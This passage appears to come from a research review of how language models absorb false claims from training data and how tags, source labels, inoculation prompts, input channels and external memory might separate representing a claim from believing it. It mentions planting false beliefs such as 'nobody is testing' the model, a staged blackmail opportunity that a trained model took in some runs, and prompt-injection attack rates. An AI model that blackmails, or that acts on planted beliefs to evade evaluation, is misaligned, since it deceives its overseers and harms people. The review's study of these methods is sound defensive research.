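The toy model shows that a claim can leak without any credulity, but it can't predict how much a real claim will leak. It treats the claim as one word and the label as a meaningless signal, and it assumes that the two weights learn equally fast and that nothing else is being trained. A real model has billions of weights and has learned from earlier training what "false" means.

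### Documents with a warning

Slocum and colleagues put a sentence at the top of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", did no better. Warnings in synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant also affected only egregious claims.

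When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. The experiment doesn't show whether training made no use of this ability or the models recognised the falsehood during training and learned the claim anyway.

Models also have trouble acting on what they know about sources in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable source. Every model made mistakes more than 35 percent of the time, although they did much better on another task that depended on source quality.

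The pattern in Slocum's results resembles the toy table, where the label makes the most difference to the least likely claims, but it may have a simpler explanation. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, and without warnings, 10,000 were enough to produce strong belief in the more plausible claims. If a warning halved the effect of each document, these claims would still have had more training than they needed. Egregious claims needed more documents even without warnings, so a weaker effect would show up there first. The test is worth repeating with 2,000 to 10,000 labelled documents, the range in which belief usually emerged.

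Rating a document as artificial doesn't do much to protect a model from believing it either. Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the synthetic documents without warnings as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterwards, it rated documents about the implanted claim as more realistic, sometimes more realistic than ordinary web pages. Once a model has learned a claim, its ratings of the documents that taught it the claim may therefore be unreliable.

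### Training a model to pretend

Another of Slocum's experiments did prevent belief in the false claims. The model was trained on conversations in which a system prompt stated the claims, labelled them false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked about the claims, the model no longer endorsed them.

The same approach worked less well with documents. An instruction at the top of each document to pretend that its contents were true completely prevented the model from believing egregious claims. It also greatly reduced belief on a test where the model reads descriptions of the true and false worlds and chooses the more likely one. But only the conversations prevented belief in all the claims.

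Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then mostly changes the part of the model that plays roles. That is plausible, but the toy calculation suggests another explanation. The system prompt contained the false facts, so the model could largely predict the answers before training. It therefore had little left to learn, and little that could carry over to its answers when it wasn't told to pretend.

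The longer warning is a problem for this explanation, because it also summarised the false story but did not stop the model from believing plausible claims. Perhaps the model was also learning to predict the summary, where nothing earlier in the text revealed the claim. Researchers could compare the two explanations by telling the model to pretend but not listing the facts. If it still didn't come to believe them, the role would explain why.

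A model can also learn to state a falsehood in every conversation without fully taking it on. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, chose 12 facts about recent events on which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained a separate model to give a false outcome for each. They produced the training data in two ways:

- One set came from a prompt that said to assert the false outcome and never acknowledge that it was false.
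- The other came from a prompt that described a world in which the false outcome had happened, with its consequences.

They removed both prompts before training, so the models saw only the resulting text. To measure how much belief in the true outcome survived, they used a truth probe:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

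A positive result means the truth still scores higher than the falsehood. After training on text from the detailed world, the result was negative for most of the facts. Models trained on the bare assertions also gave the false outcome when asked, but the truth tended to score better against the falsehood in their activations.

In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but still preferred the right answer when given several options. The truth probe's results were less clear, because the more wrong the training answers were, the less it could distinguish answers like them from true ones. The models still represented the truth in some sense, but whether they endorsed the falsehoods depends on the measure.

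The more a model still believed the truth while asserting the falsehood, the more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers it gave to unrelated questions. With one outlier excluded, the correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the inconsistency itself causes the misalignment. A dozen facts are too few to establish that, but the result suggests that training a model to say things it does not believe may be worse than changing what it believes.

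Slocum's pretending model was trained with the instruction to pretend always present, so it gave the false answers only with that instruction and stopped when the researchers removed it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead removed their prompts before training. Nothing in the training text marked the answers as pretence, and their models gave the false answers to anyone who asked.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

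People learn to trust some sources more than others, and language models can do this to some extent during training. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. When descriptions came from two sources, the models learned to favour the more reliable one. But this experiment tested only whether a model could recall the descriptions, not whether it would act on them.

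A model can recall a description without acting on it. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a single wording of each description, it almost never behaved like the chatbot described. It succeeded more often when the training text included paraphrases. So a model can be trained on a claim many times without using it, even when nothing marks the claim as false. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created realistic web documents about fictional events to study this difference between memorising a text and learning its facts.

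Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave a clearer demonstration of learning from source reliability. They marked each source with a tag made of random letters, so a model could learn what the tag meant only from the data. Their procedure had two stages:

1. They gave famous people aliases and trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions and on separate questions and answers. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers. For example, the definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and an answer said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the other tag always conflicted with the answers.
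2. They trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but without any questions and answers. Then they asked it questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions about new aliases better when they were defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each source.

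The model still learned some of the false definitions from the unreliable source, even though they made the training questions harder to answer. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition.

In a version of the experiment where the tags were right about 95 percent of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the usually unreliable source.

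One result is hard to explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had a new tag than if it had the reliable one. The pattern reversed when Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined the two training stages.

Their main explanation for the effect concerns gradients. If $L_d$ is the loss on a definition and $L_q$ the loss on a question, a small training step on the definition, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the question by about

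$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_d \cdot \nabla L_q$$

The more closely the two gradients align, the more the model learns about the question from the definition. The toy model leaks for the same reason. A labelled document changes both weights, and an unlabelled question depends on one of them, so their gradients partly align. If training could make the gradients perpendicular, the model could learn the labelled document without changing its answer to the question.

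Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients during the first stage, before the model had trained on the new definitions. The gradients for definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with the gradients for the matching questions. This supports the explanation, although it is still unclear why they align.

A smaller test used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags and skipped the first stage. Direct questions about who an alias was showed that the model had learned more from the "is" statements. Questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, showed no such advantage. The model might have ignored the "not" on those questions, or it might have learned too little from either kind of statement for a difference to show.

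Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect of apparent credibility. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and this made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

The two studies are compatible because in Krasheninnikov's experiment, other training examples showed which source was wrong. Nothing in Slocum's documents contradicted the false claim, whichever institution they cited, so the model had no new reason to discount any of them. Slocum and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kang and Choi as evidence that frequency affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. A model could then learn even a distrusted claim over a conflicting one if the training data repeated it often enough.

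### Fiction and the sense of what is real

Much training text is fiction, and models learn useful things from it that don't depend on whether its claims are true. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One was trained on fiction and the other on Wikipedia. The version trained on fiction was better at keeping track of people in a text, for example when pronouns refer to them. A model can learn how pronouns work from a novel in which Lake Geneva is salty without learning that the real lake is salty.

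If familiarity alone were enough for acceptance, models would treat famous fictional places as real, but ordinary assistants usually don't. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional places, such as Quahog, Rhode Island, as neither true nor false. It distinguishes these statements, which a model has probably met in training, from statements about things the model has never seen.

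Further training can damage this ability. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems with unusual behaviours, such as strong concern for animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented companies and AI models as if they existed. The researchers then tested the trained models on about 150 people, places, companies, objects and AI systems that the documents were not about. Some were real, some came from well-known fiction, and the researchers had made up the rest.

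For each name, Nutter and colleagues measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" with "real" rather than "fictional", averaged over several wordings. Training Qwen3-14B on the documents raised this probability from 1 to 55 percent for Harry Potter and from 3 to 53 percent for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*. They call this "reality drift".

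Nutter and colleagues also tried a method called grafting. They trained the base model on these documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the finished assistant. Researchers usually train the finished assistant directly on such documents. The table shows how much more real the models considered real things than unreal ones, in percentage points, averaged over four unusual behaviours.

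| Model | Version | Real minus made-up | Real minus fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Assistant trained on documents | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Assistant trained on documents | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 66.1 | 81.2 |

With both methods, belief in the invented entities that the documents mentioned averaged about 95 percent or higher. So a model can come to believe that particular invented things are real without becoming nearly as confused about everything else.

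The training documents were not about Harry Potter, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models had accepted a claim about him. The models may instead have learned a general bias towards guessing "real" from seeing so many unfamiliar names treated as real. People show a similar tendency to answer "true" when most of the claims they have seen are true.

Truth probes offer some evidence for this explanation. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes to the original models and then applied them to the trained ones. In Llama, the probes' score for ranking real things above fictional ones fell only from 84 to 82, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model still largely represented the difference, even though its answers reflected it much less. In Qwen, the score fell from 84 to 65, so that model seems to have lost some of the distinction or changed how it represents it.

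Labelling the start of every training document with a fixed tag, which the model did not learn to produce, lowered one Qwen assistant's average belief in fictional things from 51.7 to 25.7 percent, and in made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 percent. But the tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. The toy calculation roughly predicts this, since a label that absorbs part of an unwanted lesson will also absorb part of the wanted one.

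Drift also depends on when the model is trained on the documents. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on a mixture of the documents and ordinary web text before training it as an assistant. The final model accepted the entities from the documents as real, but its average belief in made-up things was only 5 percentage points higher than a comparison model's. The assistant training may have supplied the kind of counterexamples that remove the leak in the toy model, or it may have restored a general tendency to call unfamiliar names fictional.

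The beliefs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed far less, even when the researchers trained the finished assistant. Its average belief in fictional things rose from 1.2 to 2.1 percent, and in made-up things from 5.7 to 15.4 percent. It also learned less from the documents, so its size may not explain the difference. The large figures for Harry Potter therefore show what can happen when developers train a finished assistant on a narrow set of documents, but they are a poor guide to what happens when novels are part of ordinary training.

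### Automatic acceptance, lost sources or neither

When a model trains on a document, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights without first checking whether the document's claims are true, even though the model's activations may encode that the document is false.

This makes a model in training look like a Spinozan reader who is always interrupted before rejecting anything, but models don't accept every claim, as such a reader should. They didn't come to believe the claims that Slocum and colleagues trained them to act out in conversations, and they learned less from a source that had been wrong before. What models learn can therefore depend on context even if they don't judge claims during training, which automatic acceptance doesn't explain.

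Lost source memory fits better in some ways. A model that calls Lake Geneva salty when nobody mentions the "false" label resembles the woman who remembers the salty lake but not the novel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that a model may not have the source available when it answers. They trained a probe on the model's activations during questions about an alias, but could not use it to predict which tag had appeared in the alias's definition, or even whether the alias had been defined.

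But that failure depended on word order. In those definitions the tag came first, then the alias, then the name. When the alias came before the tag, the probe could identify the tag. People lose track of a source over time, whereas in the original word order the model may never have linked the alias to its source.

People who remember that a claim came from a novel usually stop believing it, but a reminder of the source could also have the opposite effect on a model. In the toy model, bringing back the label raises the probability of "saltwater" from .5 to .98, because the model learned to write the word after that label. A real assistant might do better by applying what it knows about the word "false". Slocum's SDF models mostly kept their beliefs when told they had just been trained on something false, but their training documents had no warnings, and the reminder did not say which claim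 was false.

So "neither" is the best description for now, although the source view comes closer. To test it more directly, researchers could train a model on documents that mark as false the claim that a certain lake is salty, and then ask about the lake in three ways: with no reminder, with the original label, and with a statement that everything the model had read about the lake's salt came from documents marked false. If the model answered correctly after that statement, the failure would resemble a person's lapse in source monitoring. If it still called the lake salty, it would have learned the claim in a way that knowledge of the source could no longer correct.

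## Training and architecture that could keep representing and endorsing apart

A model trained on the novel in which Lake Geneva is salty should be able to summarise the plot, explain why the characters go thirsty, work out which fish could live in a salty lake, and identify the novel as the source of the idea. But if a gardener asks about the real lake, it should answer that the water is safe for tomatoes, unless a reliable survey later finds salt. Removing every false text from the training data would prevent the model from endorsing the claim that the lake is salty, but would also leave it without information about the novel.

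Making models larger probably won't be enough to separate representing a claim from endorsing it. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant six false claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Teaching models about SDF beforehand, by training them on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about it, didn't reduce their belief in the implanted claims either.

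The staff of Gilbert's library could tag both fiction and non-fiction, record where each book came from, or check a book when a visitor asks for it. Developers have tried similar methods, though mostly for other purposes.

| Method | Human remedy | What experiments measured | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on documents that follow a tag | Half of a two-sided tag | Endorsement | Belief can leak to prompts without the tag |
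| Source labels in pretraining | Source record | Speed of learning, citing a source | Weaker performance when the label is missing |
| Separate input channels | Two-sided tag on every word | Obeying instructions | Software must know what kind of text each word belongs to |
| Prompts that request the bad examples | One-sided tag | Behaviour, and belief in one case | Similar prompts bring the behaviour back |
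| External memory | Source record and later check | Accuracy, use of reliability labels | Somebody must build and maintain the records |

### Believing whatever is in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe anything in one marked part of its prompt, which is nearly the opposite of this section's goal. Safety researchers sometimes need to see how a model behaves when it believes something false, for example that nobody is testing it. SDF can implant the belief, but every new set of claims requires another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace those rounds with a single one.

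Sutradhar and Roger used Claude models to invent about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and to write up to 500 documents about each fact they trained on. Each training example began with a fact inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, followed by a news article, textbook passage or other document that took the fact for granted. The model was trained to predict only the document, so it could learn a general rule to continue as if whatever was in the tag were true. They then put facts the model had never seen in the tag and asked it ordinary questions. Most of their results come from Qwen3-8B.

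On simple questions about unseen facts, the original model acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9% of answers. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate reached only 32% even with 500 documents per fact.

When the trained model followed a false fact, it cited the prompt as the source less often than the original model had. In one example, the prompt contained a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, and calculated an age of 28 years. It had just read the date in its prompt, so in a person this would be a source-monitoring error. The model still tended to cite the prompt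 for events after the end of its training data and for practical tasks such as debugging code.

To make the model cite the prompt even less often, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded answers that treated the fact as true and never named the tag or system prompt, even in the reasoning. The model then cited the prompt less, and on some tests it nearly matched models each trained on a single fact with SDF.

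The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Training on tagged documents lowered the Jacobian lens's count of falsity words right after a false fact from 0.534 to 0.013, about the same as for a true fact (0.010). The trained model also kept asserting the false fact after two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, and in 55 percent after reinforcement learning, while the original model almost never did. SDF models trained on a single fact resisted rebuttal even better, so the tag seems to produce a shallower belief than SDF does.

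The result may not carry over to larger models. After training on 1,000 or more tagged facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of them, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20 percent. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of its apparent belief as following the tag. They also staged an opportunity for blackmail for a version of this model further trained with reinforcement learning. It took the opportunity in 8 of 120 runs when a tagged statement said the situation was real and in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, which is not a clear difference.

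Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief can spoil the measure, and their failed attempts support this. An early reward gave some credit to answers that mentioned the prompt indirectly. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78 to 93 percent of the believing answers cited the prompt. In another run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a perfect belief rate. The lens and the push-back test are better evidence because neither was part of the reward. A developer with the opposite aim faces the same problem, since rewarding a model for writing "according to the novel" may teach it the phrase without changing what it would tell the gardener.

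### What the tag shows in reverse

Sutradhar and Roger found that a model's belief in false facts could depend on whether the tag was present, which is the most useful result for keeping representation and endorsement apart. They compared three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. With the tag, all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level only at the lowest rate. At two and four times that rate, the model began to believe the false facts even without the tag.

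A low learning rate alone was not enough to stop the model from endorsing the facts when the tag was absent. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on the tagged documents, the endorsement rate without the tag was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest. Their full mixture added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, which the model learned to answer as the original model would have. It also included documents with true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

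These extra examples work like the unlabelled counterexamples in the toy calculation, but most were unrelated to the false facts, and requests and questions together made up less than 6 percent of the main training mixture. That matters because nobody could write a correction for every falsehood on the web. But the comparison does not show which kind of extra example produced the effect.

The separation was also less complete inside the model than in its answers. When false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count of falsity words fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. The training seems to have made the model less critical of the system prompt as a whole. It did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. On Nutter's test, the original model rated real things 94 points more likely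 to be real than invented ones. That gap fell to 84 points after training with the tag and to an average of 62 points after ordinary SDF on a single fact.

For the reverse experiment, researchers could write documents about thousands of claims, tag each claim as established, false or fiction, and train a model on these documents mixed with untagged questions whose answers rely only on the established claims. They could then train the model on new documents tagged "false" and ask about those claims without the tag. If the model could describe the claims but did not endorse them, it would have learned what the tag means for its own later training. Sutradhar and Roger did not test this, because their new facts appeared only in the prompt.

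### Source labels in pretraining

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer with their random tags. Their model learned less from new definitions when the tag had previously marked unreliable ones. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. But it weakened with more examples per training step, and almost disappeared when each step used nearly the whole dataset. Learning in general also got worse, so it is unclear why the effect weakened. Developers who train on very large batches would still need to check that the effect occurs.

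Other researchers have labelled real pretraining text, mostly to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes the basic method. For the first 90 percent of training, each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, appears before its text. The last 10 percent omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality or topic did not produce this gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores also speed up training, but that combining them with web addresses adds no further benefit.

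These experiments measured how fast a model learns, not whether it gives less credence to unreliable sites. A tabloid's address could help a model predict the text of a story about an alien invasion without making the model doubt the story. The unlabelled final phase could help or harm, depending on its text. If it contains the same mixture as before, the model practises producing tabloid claims with no label. If the developer keeps only reliable text for that phase, the model practises producing reliable claims instead. Developers could easily compare the two versions by asking the finished models about claims that appeared only on unreliable sites.

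Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, where the researchers knew which hidden rules had produced each text. Models trained with labels did worse than those trained without them when the prompt was too short to reveal the rules, but caught up when it was longer. Many users ask one-line questions, so this problem could be common.

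Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to cite the document where it learned a fact. They generated 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, such as where they studied, and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents. Then they taught it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

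Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked best. The model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and when its answer was right, it named the right document first 47.3 percent of the time. With random numbers as identifiers, that figure fell to 39.8 percent. Both figures are far above chance, but repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80 percent. Giving the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, mostly failed.

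As an alternative to repeating the identifier, Khalifa and colleagues put it once at the end of the document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer, then name the source. This added less text to the training documents and still achieved reasonable attribution, though it made the answers longer. It resembles how people identify a source in Johnson and colleagues' theory, by recalling the details that came with the claim.

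Putting an identifier at the start of each document also made the model much worse at answering questions. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it had come to depend on seeing the identifier before recalling the facts. A developer would want roughly this for a novel, because the model would then recall the novel's claims mainly when the context involved the novel. But labelling every document at the start is risky, because facts from reliable documents may become harder to recall too.

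The experiment tested whether the model could cite a source, not whether it believed the source. Every document was equally reliable, so the model had no reason to doubt any of them. A model that can name a novel as the source of a claim has the information it needs to check the claim later, but it must still do so. Documents containing more facts were also harder to cite.

### Separate channels for different kinds of text

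Anyone can write a label in ordinary words, so a web page can contain the sentence "The following comes from an encyclopedia". Software could instead mark the text by changing the numbers that represent each word when it enters the model, which no wording in the text can reproduce.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by addition. The model learns one list of numbers for each kind of text (system prompt, user message, data and the model's own output), and adds it to the usual numbers for every token of that kind:

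$$e = e_{\text{token}} + s_{\text{kind}}$$

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the numbers instead. Tokens in an instruction keep their usual numbers. For tokens in data, such as the contents of an email, the numbers go in pairs and each pair turns by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

The same word therefore enters the model in two forms, and the rotation adds no new weights. Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six existing models and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions. In their test, a model scored well if it ignored an unrelated instruction hidden in the data but followed the same instruction when it appeared among the real ones. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that marked data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. The additive method brought no consistent improvement.

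ASIDE also made the models more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in text. On one benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, although it did not change on another set of attacks. From the first layer onwards, probes on one of the models could perfectly distinguish instructions from data. When Zverev and colleagues encoded the hidden instruction like a real one, without the rotation, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was responsible for the resistance.

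*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot fully separate instructions from data when both use the same representations. It found that 61.5 to 82.3 percent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, so a token alone does not reveal which kind of text it belongs to. This overlap is a weaker objection to ASIDE, which gives the same token two representations.

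But all of these results concern whether a model obeys text, not whether it believes it. A model could ignore the instruction "Forward this message to everyone" in an email and still believe the email's claim that Lake Geneva is salty. Believing what it reads as data would often be right, since encyclopedias are data too. To affect endorsement, the channels would have to distinguish reference works from fiction, or assertions from denials. Zverev and colleagues note that further transformations could represent more than two kinds of text, but they did not try this.

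Separate input channels would in effect label every word as something the model should only represent or something it should also endorse. They would suit an assistant that receives a novel through one part of a program and a map through another. Pretraining is harder because web pages don't come with these labels. A newspaper article may quote a lie in one sentence and correct it in the next, so one channel for the whole article would be too coarse.

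### Framing bad examples as requested

Slocum's instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, which other researchers use to limit what a model learns from bad behaviour in its training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

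Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Several of their results support this. An instruction worked only if it described the unwanted behaviour, and one with similar wording but no such description had no effect. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected it against learning to speak Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

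But the unwanted behaviour often remains available. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same format as the training examples. They then added an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", during training. Seven of the ten models trained this way gave the name at most 1 percent of the time without the prompt.

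When given the prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt made the behaviour much harder to bring back. Still, a prompt can evidently act as a cue even when it contains a denial. Similarly, reminding a model that the lake was salty only in a novel might make it more likely to call the lake salty.

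*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why some prompts bring back an inoculated behaviour. The prompts that did so most strongly put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had been in during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

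Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on confidently wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers. They then measured how often the models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions, but not whether the models believed the wrong answers. Under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave such replies 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave none under a prompt that asked for right answers. The lower rate after training on its own answers fits Tan's explanation, since a model has less to learn from text it would have written anyway.

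Inoculation is therefore a one-sided tag that marks only the bad examples, like the library that tags only fiction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) makes the tag closer to two-sided by adding examples with neutral prompts and examples with prompts that forbid the behaviour. Across six experimental setups, leaving out the forbidding prompts made the behaviour more common, on average, under prompts that did not request it. The effect of leaving out the neutral prompts was uncertain. Sutradhar and Roger's extra examples also suggest that a model learns the limits of a mark from examples where the mark is absent or different.

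Slocum's pretending experiments remain the only direct test of whether this kind of framing prevents belief in false claims. The results were weaker with documents, which is discouraging for pretraining because nearly all of its text is documents.

### Memory outside the weights

A more radical approach is to keep facts out of the weights as far as possible. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks facts up in a database while it writes. A smaller model first extracts factual statements from the pretraining text and stores them as short records. The main model learns to look up a record instead of having to remember the fact. The main model predicted text better than an ordinary model and stated facts more precisely, without getting worse at understanding language.

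In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model searches its database with a list of numbers instead of words, which makes its requests more flexible. With 360 million weights, it predicted text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both far larger models.

These experiments measured accuracy and did not compare sources. But a database, unlike a model's weights, has an obvious place to store a claim's source. A record for the novel might read "Lake Geneva; water; salty; source: novel; standing: fiction". A developer could correct the record without retraining the model. The record could also be wrong from the start, if the program that extracts facts stores "Lake Geneva is salty" and omits that a character said it.

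A stored source helps only if the model uses it properly. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studied models that search for evidence and receive a reliability label with each result. The researchers wanted the evidence to decide the verdict, and the label to affect only the model's confidence and whether it searched further. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the labels shifted confidence and searching in the intended direction. The researchers note that a label may be wrong or out of date, and that an attacker could change it without changing the evidence.

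Moving in the right direction does not mean moving far enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions together with a source's prediction and a statement of how often that source was right. Suppose there are four options, the source is right with probability $r$, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three. By Bayes' rule, its prediction should change the log-odds of the option it picks by

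$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25 percent this is zero, because the source does no better than chance. At 5 percent it is −1.8 and at 1 percent −3.5, so the model should move away from the prediction, and at 0 percent it should rule the option out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the prediction at 25 percent and even at 0 percent, although they were told how reliable the source was. They also moved further towards it at 1 percent than at 5 percent.

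A program outside the model could apply the source record more strictly, for example by returning records from novels only when the user asks about a novel. That would keep the salty lake out of advice on tomatoes. But the separation would then depend on the program, and the model might still endorse any record it received.
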